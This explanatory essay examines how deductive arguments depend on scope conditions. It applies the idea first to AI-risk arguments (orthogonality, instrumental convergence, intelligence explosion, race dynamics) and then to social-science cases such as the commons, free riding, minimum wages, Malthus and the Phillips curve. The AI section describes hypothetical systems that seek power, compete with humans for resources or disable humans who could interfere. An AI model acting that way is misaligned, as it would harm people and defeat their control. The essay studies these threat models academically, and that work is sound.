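# Deductive arguments about AI risk and the conditions they assume

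## What a scope condition is, and which AI arguments depend on one

Since the 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to work out what very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would do and whether it would be dangerous. Several of the best-known arguments were made before anyone had such systems to observe, so they are deductive. Their premises are mostly general claims about intelligence, goals and competition, rather than observations of particular machines. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, but a valid argument may still not apply to a particular case.

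If a café raises the price of its coffee, it will sell fewer cups, provided that its customers' incomes and alternatives stay the same. If the only other café on the street closes that same week, the reasoning is still valid, but it can no longer be used to predict this café's sales because the customers' alternatives have changed.

Four arguments about AI raise the same question. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (what an agent values for its own sake). Instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, is the claim that agents of many kinds will pursue certain instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, because these help with most final goals. The intelligence explosion, which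 the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 and the philosopher David Chalmers set out as a numbered argument in 2010, is self-accelerating progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Race dynamics, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith included in a longer case for concern in 2022, are the pressure on competing developers or states to trade safety for speed.

### Scope conditions and other assumptions

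Sociologists use the term "scope condition" for a fact that must hold in a given setting for an argument or theory to apply there. The theory-building glossary Wikitheoria similarly defines it as "a statement establishing a provisional domain in which propositions are applicable". In a 1985 article in the *American Sociological Review*, subtitled "Imperatives for Evaluating Theory", Henry Walker and Bernard Cohen argued that such conditions should be stated openly. A theory with no stated scope is a claim about every case, so a single counterexample anywhere counts against it. Once its author has said where it applies, critics know where to look for one.

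A study run outside a theory's scope does not test the theory. Foschi (1997), in *On Scope Conditions*, took her examples from expectation states theory, a research programme on how inequalities arise among people working on a task in groups. A party of friends with nothing to decide is not a task group, so their behaviour does not count against the theory. Foschi also discussed how to design an experiment that meets the scope conditions and how to check afterwards that it did. Checking matters as much as design, because a laboratory group may not care about the task it has been set.

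Scope conditions are also easy to abuse. *Scope*, a chapter in a methods book, uses Hooke's law as its simple case. A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, but only up to a point, beyond which it deforms permanently. The chapter also describes how a poor fit with the data can lead scholars to restrict a theory's scope. If they do this often enough, no evidence can count against the theory. The spring's limit is justified because anyone can find it by pulling on the spring, but a theorist who adds a limit only after an unwelcome result, with no other reason to believe in it, is making an excuse for the theory.

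Only some unrealistic assumptions are scope conditions, and economists have argued about the difference for decades. Milton Friedman defended the false assumptions of economic models, and even claimed that more significant theories have more unrealistic ones. The philosopher Alan Musgrave replied in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (1981) that Friedman had confused three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption is that some factor has too small an effect to matter. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption only makes the theory easier to work out.

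The same sentence can be used in any of these ways. Uskali Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, uses the example "the economy is closed", meaning that it has no exports or imports. This is false of nearly every real economy. But an economist may use it to mean that foreign trade makes a negligible difference to, say, the inflation rate, which may be true. That is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, which depends more on trade, and more likely if the central bank wants a rough forecast rather than a precise one. Or the economist may mean that the model applies only to economies with little or no trade, which is a domain assumption (Mäki prefers "applicability"). Or a textbook may begin with a closed economy and add trade in a later chapter. The assumption is then only a step in teaching and makes no claim about any country, so it doesn't support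 a conclusion about a real one.

A scope condition is what Musgrave calls a domain assumption, though a false negligibility assumption does the same damage to an argument. The distinction matters because, as Musgrave conjectured, an assumption may change type under criticism. "This factor is negligible" may become "the theory covers only cases without this factor", and then "this is just a simplification to get started". If nobody notices the change, people keep quoting the original conclusion at full strength long after its defenders have stopped claiming that the factor is negligible.

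### Tendencies and outcomes

An argument's forecast can be wrong even when all its stated conditions hold. John Stuart Mill explained why in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844). Economists of his day reasoned as if people wanted nothing but wealth, checked only by a dislike of work and a taste for present luxuries. None of them believed this, just as no geometer believes that real lines have no breadth. Their conclusions were therefore true "in the abstract", and anyone applying them to a real country had to allow for other influences, which Mill called disturbing causes and compared to friction in mechanics.

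Such reasoning establishes a tendency, meaning a push in one direction that other causes may outweigh, rather than a prediction of what will happen. Mill's example was a balloon. The law is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, and it applies to the balloon too, even though the air holds it up. Someone who believes instead that all heavy bodies fall has to call the balloon an exception. The air also slows a falling stone, but not enough to keep it from falling.

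Mill thought highly of deduction and held that it could apply to cases nobody had seen. A theorist who knows how people behave when they have power over others could infer that an absolute king will misuse his power, and the inference would be just as certain if no absolute king had ever lived. The AI arguments have much the same form. But Mill warned that most effects have several causes, and that a theorist who misses one may "reason justly from all the others, and only be the further wrong". Rereading the argument is unlikely to reveal the missing cause, and a neat chain of deductions makes things worse because people mistake its neatness for evidence. Mill's remedy was to compare the theory's predictions with what happens, since a mismatch is often the only sign of an overlooked cause.

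The deduction about the café can mislead its owner in several ways. A condition may be false, as when the rival café shuts. A condition may hold too weakly to matter, as when there is another café but it is forty minutes away, and hardly anyone will walk that far to save on a coffee. Or every condition may hold, but some other cause may outweigh the effect. For example, a large office may open next door, so that the café sells more coffee at the higher price than it did at the lower one. The owner was still right that raising the price tends to drive some customers away, even though total sales rose.

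Chalmers states the conditions for his version of the intelligence explosion argument explicitly, which few of the other arguments' proponents do. Each line of the argument includes the words "absent defeaters", and Chalmers lists possible defeaters, such as disasters, resource shortages, or a decision by people or machines not to continue.

### What a failed condition leaves standing

If one of these conditions fails, the danger may still be real. An argument of the form "if C, then Q" gives no reason to believe or disbelieve Q once C turns out to be false. The café whose rival has closed may still lose customers because the council is digging up the road. Logicians call the mistake of inferring that Q is false because C is false "denying the antecedent".

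Probabilities make the point more exactly. For any condition C and conclusion Q,

P(Q) = P(Q | C) × P(C) + P(Q | not C) × P(not C).

A valid argument from C to Q sets one of these terms, P(Q | C), to 1. Suppose someone thinks C is 60% likely and that Q has a 20% chance if C is false. Their probability for Q is then 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 68%. If they learn that C is false, it drops to 20%. People who relied on the argument should then be much less confident in Q, but an objection to C doesn't lower the remaining 20%, which rests on other grounds.

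How much is left over depends on how closely the arguments are connected, and the AI arguments are only loosely connected. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for catastrophic risk in four parts. AI systems might seek power because power is useful for so many goals, which is instrumental convergence. They might get it by becoming far more capable than people, possibly through an intelligence explosion. This could end in catastrophe because the systems might compete with humans for resources, or disable humans who could interfere. People might still deploy such systems, partly because rival companies and governments are in a hurry. The orthogonality thesis is a reply to the objection that a machine as intelligent as a person would come to want roughly what people want.

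For most of these questions, the case has more than one answer. If instrumental convergence were false, people could still deliberately give a system power-seeking goals. If there were no intelligence explosion, AI systems might still gain power through sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy, or because humans gave it to them, as an army might give them control of its drones. Even without a race, developers might release a dangerous system that had looked safe in testing. So a critic who refutes one argument makes the conclusion less likely but doesn't disprove it. The case does need an answer to every question, though, so a critic who could rule out all the answers to any one of them would defeat it.

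Instrumental convergence and orthogonality both concern systems that have goals, and that assumption has no obvious substitute. The researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people can build very capable AI without any goals of the relevant sort. If Drexler is right, and developers do build AI that way, the problem of power-seeking does not arise for those systems. A condition can also be offset rather than removed. Bales and colleagues mention the reply that causing a catastrophe is bad for business, so even a greedy company has reason to invest in safety. That incentive pushes against competitive pressure, like the air under Mill's balloon, and which of the two is stronger is a question of fact.

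The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a subtler difficulty in 2015, when he pointed out that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have. Designers' intentions, training methods and technical limits will all narrow these down, so a thesis about most *possible* goals might be, in the words of Bales and colleagues, "true but irrelevant". This looks like the most serious of the problems, because no proof about possible goals can remove it. It also applies to critics such as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who reached some negative results about instrumental convergence by assuming that an AI system's desires come at random from the space of all possible desires. We can't say which real systems his results are about until we answer Musgrave's question, which is whether random choice stands in for training because the difference is negligible, marks out the only systems the results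 cover, or is there to make the mathematics manageable.

Bales and colleagues advise reading the whole case as an attempt to show that catastrophe is plausible, not to prove it or even to show that it is very probable. That seems right, because a valid argument whose premises are only likely can show at best that its conclusion is likely.

### Unstated assumptions in the published literature

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions that arguments rely on in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or to its control over its own future. On 27 September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and found 188 distinct items. From the abstracts, they selected 110 papers in English that were mainly about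 existential risk and AI's part in it, then dropped 29 after reading them in full. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining papers.

The reviewers report that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans, and treat success at games and benchmarks as a sign of general ability. A considerable share discuss consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often assuming that machines will acquire them as their performance improves. Estimates of dates and probabilities are very common, and one paper gives a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years. The reviewers found that almost none of the papers discuss the material, economic and political circumstances that the forecasts require, such as chips, data, investment and regulation. They name a few exceptions, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that limits on hardware and falling research productivity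 will hold back an intelligence explosion.

The assumption about sentience hardly affects the four arguments, because the case that Bales and colleagues describe requires machines only to be good at things that bring power, not to be conscious or to have humanlike desires. Leaving out chips and money matters more, because an argument about an intelligence explosion depends on a supply of computing power, and an argument about a race depends on rivals having something to gain.

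The review has limits. Bareis and colleagues say they were looking for "deficiencies, omissions, inaccuracies", a phrase they quote, and they report their results as "many papers" or "almost no contribution", without counts. They acknowledge that the two databases miss some publications and points of view. This gap is large for this subject because much of the argument has taken place in books and blogs, and a search limited to articles excluded works such as Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Their conclusion that the feared futures are "wishful worries", rather than plausible ones that policymakers should prioritize, also goes beyond their evidence. An author who never mentions a condition has made an incomplete case, but the condition may still hold, and reading the papers more closely will not settle whether it does.

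## Social-science deductions that evidence overturned

Social scientists have reasoned from general premises for much longer than AI researchers have, so they have had time to find out which of their conditions held. Four of their deductions became famous well before anyone had tested them properly: that people will ruin any resource they share, that they will not pay for something they can enjoy for free, that a minimum wage reduces employment, and that higher wages lead to more births until there are so many workers that wages fall again. Each conclusion follows from its premises, but evidence later showed that people had applied it too widely. These four were chosen because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often deductions fail, and the next section covers some that held. They do help show where deductions can go wrong, because the fault was in a different place each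 time.

### The tragedy of the commons

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) argued that herdsmen will ruin a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose twenty herdsmen share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $200 of damage to the grass. The owner bears $10 of the damage and gains $90, while the group as a whole loses $100. Every other herdsman has the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin saw the same logic in overfishing of the oceans and dumping of waste in rivers. His remedies were private property and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines.

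Hardin said that the pasture was open to all, but he took for granted that the herdsmen would keep making their decisions separately. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared them with prisoners who cannot coordinate because their jailers keep them in separate cells. But nobody keeps herdsmen apart, so they can meet, agree on a limit and watch one another.

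There was a serious reason to doubt that herdsmen would make and enforce their own rules. Drawing up rules takes work, and a herdsman who stays at home benefits from them as much as the people who wrote them. Catching and punishing rule-breakers is also unpleasant work that benefits everyone. A selfish herdsman would leave both jobs to others. Many theorists therefore added a second deduction to the first, concluding that rules had to come from outside, usually from a government.

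Field evidence went against the deduction. Villagers in the Swiss Alps have managed pastures and forests in common for several centuries, as Haller et al. describe, and one of those villages, Törbel, became a central case in Ostrom's book. A rule there from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Winter hay came mostly from a family's own land, so neighbours could easily tell who was cheating. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, also cited a study of more than a hundred irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers who ran their own crude systems of mud, rock and sticks got higher yields than farmers on government systems with modern concrete and iron headworks.

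In the 1950s and 1960s many developing countries nationalised their land and water. The local users' rules lost their legal force, but the governments lacked the money and staff to police the resources themselves, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. Ostrom lists studies of the harm this did to forests in Thailand, Nepal, India and parts of Africa. These cases support Hardin, because people behaved much as he said they would once the rules had gone.

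Villages that kept their pastures may differ from other villages in ways that nobody recorded, a problem that experiments avoid. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk, groups whose members could fine one another, and groups that could do both. The three researchers set out the whole series of experiments in a 1994 book, and Ostrom later summarised the yields.

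Eight people played for 20 to 30 rounds. In each round every player had 10 tokens (25 in another version) to divide between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared one. If the group put X tokens into the shared investment, each of those tokens paid

23 − 0.25X cents.

The group earns the most when its eight players put a total of 36 tokens into the shared investment, which then pays 14 cents per token. But any one player can then gain by moving another token into it, because that player collects nearly all of the return on the token while all eight bear the fall in the rate. If everyone is selfish and calculates correctly, each player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and each token pays only 7 cents. The group then earns about 40% of the extra money that the shared investment could have earned over the safe one.

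| What the players could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but invest | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before each round | close to 100% | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | not run | 39%, or no gain after costs |
| Talk once, then fine one another | not run | 85%, or 69% after costs |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | not run | 93% |

When they couldn't talk, the groups with 10 tokens earned very close to what game theory predicts for selfish players. Talking raised their extra earnings almost to the maximum, although in theory it should have changed nothing, since no one could enforce a promise. Players broke their word in only 19 of 368 opportunities. When somebody did, the others were angry, and a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to get that player to keep the agreement again.

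The results from the groups with 25 tokens don't fit either side's account well. The selfish prediction was still 64 tokens in total, but these groups invested so much more that they would have earned slightly more by ignoring the shared investment altogether. Their members seem to have followed a rule of thumb, putting in more until the return collapsed and then pulling back. The 93% also calls for some caution. Of the six groups that could write their own rules, four did, and the two that didn't earned 56%. With so few groups, we can't tell how much the rules helped and how much the four groups were more cooperative to begin with.

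Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, accepted that his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged", but insisted that ruin was still inevitable in an unmanaged commons. This restriction is fair because anyone can check whether a fishery has catch limits before counting the fish. Evidence from fisheries supports the narrower claim fairly well. Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, found that regions with less developed management had about three times the harvest rates of intensively managed regions, and half the abundance of fish. "Inevitable" is still too strong, because Hardin himself had said in 1968 that war, poaching and disease could keep herds small enough for an open pasture to last for centuries.

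People disagree about how thoroughly Ostrom refuted Hardin. Her laboratory groups used limits and fines, which are a form of the mutual coercion by mutual agreement that Hardin had recommended. She showed that users can often arrange this themselves, but she wrote in 1990 that some users solve the problem and others do not, and that no coherent theory explained the difference. Eight people in a room, or a few hundred in an Alpine valley, can also monitor one another in a way that is impossible for everyone who shares the atmosphere. In her later work, she called for larger bodies alongside the local ones to settle conflicts and manage global resources.

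### Self-interested free riding

A more general deduction also starts from a selfish person. Suppose a radio station depends on donations. One listener's $20 makes almost no difference to whether the station survives, and the listener can tune in either way. A selfish listener therefore gives nothing, and if all the listeners are selfish, there is no station. Economists call such a station a public good, because people can enjoy it without paying, and they call the listeners who don't pay free riders. The deduction assumes what Henrich et al. (2004) call the "selfishness axiom", that people try to maximise their own material gains and expect everyone else to do the same.

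The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames thought economists had accepted the conclusion based on the argument and a few everyday examples. Their paper *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981) separated a weak version of the conclusion, that groups will provide less of a public good than would be best for them, from a strong version, that they will provide virtually none.

In the basic experiment, 32 high-school students in Wisconsin took part by telephone and post. Each had 225 tokens to invest and believed they were in a group of eighty. A token earned one cent in a private account and about 2.2 cents in the group account, but all eighty members shared the group account's earnings equally, so a student who put a token there gave up a cent to get back less than three hundredths of a cent. Each student would have earned $4.95 if everybody had put all their tokens into the group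 account, and $2.25 if nobody had put in any.

To check that they had the theory right, Marwell and Ames sent a version of the experiment to seven prominent experts. Six made predictions, and five of them agreed that theory implied contributions of nothing or almost nothing. The experts' own guesses nevertheless averaged about 20%, and the students contributed 42%.

Marwell and Ames then changed the conditions to see whether the result would disappear. Students who had played before gave 47% of their tokens. Telling players that the group had so far given 7% of its tokens, or 88%, hardly changed what they did. Raising the stakes fivefold did lower contributions, to between 28% and 35%. Incoming university students who had to spend the group's earnings together, on a party or a hi-fi for their dormitory floor, gave 84%. Only one group, 32 first-semester graduate students in economics, came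 close to behaving as the theory predicted, giving 20%. More than a third of them either refused to say what a fair contribution would be or gave an answer too complicated to classify. The experiment could not show whether economics attracts people who behave this way or trains them to.

These results refute the strong version for people who decide once, but they are weaker evidence against it when the same people play repeatedly. In repeated games, contributions typically start at around half and then fall towards zero. A defender of the theory can say that the players are slowly learning what is good for them. Another explanation is that many people are willing to give as long as others do, and withholding their own money is their only way to punish free riders.

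The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter told these apart by giving players a second way to get back at free riders. In their experiment, groups of four had 20 tokens each per round, and every token in the common fund paid 0.4 of a token to each member. Players could then pay to reduce someone else's earnings. A selfish player would never do this, so if all players were selfish, the option would have made no difference. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished free riders heavily, and more so the further they fell below the group's standard. In the version published in 2000, fixed groups contributed about 38% of their tokens without punishment and 85% with it. Even when the groups changed every round, so that a punisher would not benefit if the free rider later contributed more, contributions rose from about 19% to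 58%. These results are hard to explain if players were merely learning to be selfish.

The ultimatum game is a simpler test of the selfishness axiom. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. If the sum is $20 and the smallest unit is $1, a selfish proposer should offer $1 and a selfish responder should accept it. But the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2000) reports that proposers in industrial societies offer an average of 40% to 50%, most commonly half, and that responders often reject low offers.

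But most of those players were students. When Henrich took the game to the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was 26% and responders almost never refused. He and eleven other field researchers then ran experiments in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reported that the selfish prediction failed in all 15. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, people often rejected offers of more than half. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation with people outside their families.

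The finding that replaced the selfishness axiom, that people split things roughly evenly and punish those who don't, also held only under a certain condition. Researchers who had tested only students could not have known this, because all their groups met the condition.

The weak version of the free-riding hypothesis holds nearly everywhere. In Marwell and Ames's anonymous, one-off games, groups consistently fell short of the best result, and Ostrom repeated in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that isolated, anonymous people take too much from a shared resource. The strong version is most nearly true late in repeated games without punishment. Ostrom also said that the selfish model predicts well where competition selects for people who maximise their own returns, and much of business meets that condition.

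Some economists doubt that the generosity was as large as it looked. In most of these games the selfish choice is to give nothing, and since nobody can give less than that, any mistake by a selfish player looks like generosity. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, randomly changed how much each player's private tokens were worth relative to the public good from one round to the next. They saw much more free riding than earlier experimenters had, and hardly any decline in contributions over time. Error may well account for part of the 42%, but it does not explain well the 84% in the dormitory experiment, or why people pay to punish strangers.

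### Minimum wages and jobs

Economists long reasoned about wages as the café owner did about the price of coffee. In a competitive market, employers hire until one more worker would bring in less than the going wage. If a law raises the wage, some workers then cost more than they bring in, and employers let them go.

The deduction assumes that an employer has to take the going wage as given. Some employers have wage-setting power, or monopsony, because their workers would find it hard to go elsewhere. Suppose a restaurant employs ten people at $10 an hour and would have to offer $11 to attract an eleventh. It can't easily pay the newcomer more than the others, so it has to give all of them a raise. The eleventh worker therefore costs $21 an hour, $11 in wages plus a $1 raise for each of the other ten. If an extra worker brings in $15, the restaurant stays at ten. Now a law sets the minimum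 at $11. The restaurant has to pay the ten that much anyway, so the eleventh costs only $11 and is worth hiring. But if the minimum were $16, employing any of these workers would lose money. The same employer might therefore employ more people after a small increase in the minimum wage and fewer after a large one.

George Stigler himself described this exception in the 1946 article that became a standard statement of the case against minimum wages. He thought a minimum wage could exploit it only if set skilfully for each employer, which a single national minimum could not do. In the terms Musgrave used for economic assumptions, Stigler treated wage-setting power as negligible for policy. For decades afterwards, many economists taught the conclusion as though it had no exceptions.

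New Jersey then provided a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one factor for some groups and not for others. In April 1992 the state raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states by telephone, before the rise and again about eight months later. In *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1993), they found that employment in New Jersey had risen by 13% relative to Pennsylvania. Within New Jersey, restaurants that already paid enough to be unaffected by the rise had the same employment growth as those in Pennsylvania, while restaurants that had to raise wages took on staff.

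Most of the 13% difference came from a fall in employment in Pennsylvania, where the law had not changed. In the version published in 1994, the average New Jersey restaurant went only from 20.4 full-time-equivalent workers to 21.0, while the average Pennsylvania restaurant fell from 23.3 to 21.2. The estimate therefore assumes that employment at New Jersey's restaurants would have fallen similarly without the change in the law, which is plausible for neighbouring states.

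David Neumark and William Wascher doubted the answers to the telephone survey. For *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, they obtained payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains. Changes in employment varied three times as much in the survey as in the payroll data, which suggests that many managers had given imprecise answers. By the time the critique appeared in a journal in 2000, Neumark and Wascher estimated that fast-food employment had fallen about 4% in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger, in a reply also titled *Minimum Wages and Employment*, pointed out that Richard Berman, a lobbyist for the restaurant industry, had assembled the first part of the payroll sample. Using government records, they concluded that the minimum-wage increase probably had no effect on employment in the industry, or possibly a small positive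 one.

Evidence from one border, one industry and eight months could not settle whether minimum wages reduce employment. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz et al., 2019) examined 138 increases in American states between 1979 and 2016. Over the five years after an increase, the number of jobs that disappeared just below the new minimum nearly matched the number that appeared at or just above it. Affected workers' wages rose by about 7%, and the estimated change in their employment was slightly positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

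Reviews of the research still describe the minimum wage's effect on employment in very different tones. In *Myth or Measurement*, David Neumark and Peter Shirley (2022) found that nearly 80% of the preferred estimates in American studies were negative. In *Own-Wage Elasticity*, Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer (2024), who had both worked on the study of the 138 increases, compared job losses with the pay rises that caused them across 72 published studies. In the median study, a 10% rise in affected workers' pay went with a 1.3% fall in their employment. The two reviews are easier to reconcile than their tones suggest, because an effect can be negative in most studies and still be small.

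None of the restaurant comparisons measured wage-setting power, so they can't show whether it explains the small effect. Card and Krueger even found evidence that New Jersey's restaurants had raised their prices, which fits the simplest version of that explanation badly, since a restaurant with more staff should serve more meals and charge less for them. A better test compares places where employers have more power with places where they have less. José Azar and colleagues did this in *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labour Market Concentration* and found that minimum wages reduced employment where many firms competed for workers, but had no negative effect, or even a positive one, where a few firms did most of the hiring. That is strong support for the missing condition, though other causes, such as customers who will pay a little more for a burger, probably matter as well.

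The original deduction still holds where employers compete hard for staff. It must also hold when the minimum wage is high enough, since no restaurant can keep paying workers more than they bring in. Cengiz and colleagues studied increases that set the minimum at 37% to 59% of the median wage, so their result gives little guidance about a minimum of 80%. The belief that a minimum that high would eliminate many jobs rests mostly on deduction, but it is probably right.

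### Malthus on income and births

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can grow by at most a fixed amount in the same period. He assumed that Britain started with seven million people and enough food for them. On his argument, after a century it would have 112 million people and food for 35 million.

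Malthus expected hunger, disease and late marriage to stop Britain's population from growing long before it reached 112 million. He argued that when wages rise, people marry earlier and have more children, and fewer of the children die. The number of workers then grows faster than the land can feed them, so wages fall until births and deaths balance again. By this reasoning, a better plough makes everyone richer for a generation or two, after which its only lasting effect is a more crowded country.

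Malthus's loop requires food production to grow slowly and higher incomes to lead to more births. The first condition failed. World population has grown from roughly one billion in Malthus's time to more than eight billion, yet people on average eat better. But faster growth in food production alone would only have postponed the problem, since no technology can keep pace forever with a population that doubles every 25 years. The loop broke because the second condition failed too.

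Between 1801 and 1901, the population of England and Wales grew from about 9 million to 32 million, and workers' real wages at least doubled. Families began to shrink in the 1870s, although Malthus's reasoning implied that they would grow as wages rose. The average fell from nearly five children per woman to fewer than two by the 1930s. Most of the world has since followed. The global average has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1950s to about 2.3, and women in richer countries generally have fewer children than those in poorer ones. Demographers disagree about how much of the decline is due to falling child mortality, the cost of schooling, women's wages or contraception.

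Higher income still tends, in Mill's sense, to raise births. Births usually dip in recessions, but other causes have outweighed the effect of income for a century and a half.

The argument fits the centuries before Malthus much better. After the Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of England's people in 1348–49, labour became scarce and real wages rose for generations. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield's *The Population History of England, 1541–1871* reconstructed births, marriages and deaths from the registers of 404 parishes and found that marriages rose and fell with real wages, after a delay. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor's *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) compared societies around the world in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Those with better land and an earlier start in farming had denser populations but were hardly any richer.

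Economic historians still disagree about how strong the feedback between wages and population was. Wrigley and Schofield found only a weak connection between wages and deaths in England, so late marriage limited population there much more than famine did. Others find a much stronger connection in the Middle Ages. Income estimates for the year 1000 are also rough, so a finding of "hardly any richer" deserves some caution.

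Malthus's argument depended on a condition that held when he wrote but later failed. Someone who checked his essay in 1798 against the previous 250 years of English parish registers would have found that marriages followed wages, and would have had good reason to believe him. But French couples had already begun to have fewer children, a warning that the condition might not last.

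## Deductions that held up, and the kinds of evidence that decide

Centuries of evidence supported Malthus's argument before it failed. In the late 1960s, the American economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps made a deduction that went against most of the evidence of the time, and events confirmed it within a few years.

### Inflation and unemployment

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips plotted British wage growth against unemployment from 1861 to 1957 and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented the Phillips curve as a "menu of choice" between unemployment and stable prices. They knew the trade-off might shift as people's expectations changed. But *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought* (Mankiw and Reis, 2018) points out that Samuelson and Solow treated this as a caveat, and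 that most readers concluded a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting some inflation.

Friedman disagreed in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1967. He started from the fact that workers and employers care about what a wage will buy. If prices have been steady for years and the central bank starts to expand the money supply, spending and prices rise. Workers still expect steady prices, so a slightly higher wage looks like a good offer, while labour has become cheap for employers compared with what they can charge for their goods. Employers hire more people and unemployment falls. Then workers notice the higher prices and ask for raises to match. Once they get the raises, employers have no reason to keep the extra staff. Unemployment returns to where it started, which Friedman called its natural rate, but inflation stays up.

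Economists now write the argument as

inflation = expected inflation − a × (unemployment − natural rate),

where a is a positive number. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, a is 0.5, and people expect whatever inflation they had last year. If prices have been steady, a government that wants 3% unemployment can have it for 1% inflation in the first year. In the second year people expect 1%, so it takes 2%, and in the third year it takes 3%. In a passage that Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, reproduces, Friedman used the same 3% target and concluded that only accelerating inflation could hold unemployment there.

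Phelps published much the same argument at about the same time. He and Friedman didn't cite each other, and Mankiw and Reis think the two probably reached it independently. Friedman and Anna Schwartz had published a long monetary history of the United States a few years earlier, but Friedman's address was mostly theory.

The argument depended on how fully expected inflation feeds into wages and prices. If workers who expect 4% inflation get raises only 2 percentage points larger than they otherwise would, their labour stays cheap and part of the trade-off is permanent. The first economists to estimate this found that a one-point rise in expected inflation raised wages and prices by less than one point, according to *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* (Hall and Sargent, 2017). But inflation had been low for most of the years they could study, so their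 data gave little evidence of what people would do if it stayed high.

The missing data came in over the next few years. American consumer prices rose by 1.6% in 1965 and 5.5% in 1969, while unemployment fell to 3.5%. This was consistent with a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. By 1971, however, unemployment was back to about 6% with inflation still above 4%, and in 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation 9%. Hall and Sargent say that this experience, together with new theories of expectations, persuaded economists of Friedman's view that the pass-through was complete.

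The 1970s were an imperfect test, because the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment anyway. But the trade-off had already worsened by 1971. Some economists, a minority according to Mankiw and Reis, still doubt that unemployment always returns to a rate that monetary policy can't affect. They argue that a long recession can cause lasting unemployment, a possibility Samuelson and Solow had also mentioned.

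### Rent control

The usual argument against rent control has the same form as the one against minimum wages. If landlords can't charge the market rent, they will gradually stop renting out their properties, and the resulting shortage will push up rents on the rest.

San Francisco introduced rent control in 1979 but exempted small apartment buildings. In 1994 voters ended the exemption for those built before 1980. Similar small buildings put up a few years apart therefore came under different rules, for a reason unrelated to their tenants or owners in 1994. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, used this difference to measure the effects of rent control. Tenants in the newly controlled buildings became nearly 20% more likely to stay at their address. Their landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, mainly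 by selling to owner-occupiers and by redeveloping buildings so that the law no longer applied.

The 2018 working paper also estimated that the loss of supply had raised rents across the city by 5.1%. The three economists' brief for the Cato Institute put the cost to tenants at $2.9 billion, 42% of it borne by people who had not yet moved to San Francisco.

The 5.1% is less certain than the 15%. The economists could compare controlled buildings with uncontrolled ones to see what landlords did, but this comparison couldn't show what citywide rents would otherwise have been, because people looking for a flat consider both kinds of building and a shortage in one raises rents in the other. The researchers instead had to estimate how strongly rents respond to supply. Some of the lost rental homes also went to buyers who would otherwise have rented, which reduced demand as well as supply. In the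 abstract of the March 2019 version, Diamond and colleagues drop the number and write only that the lost supply "likely drove up market rents".

The deduction about supply held up, and the one about citywide rents probably did too. But people already living in San Francisco when the law changed benefited on balance, at the expense of later arrivals, so neither deduction implies that rent control is bad for tenants in general.

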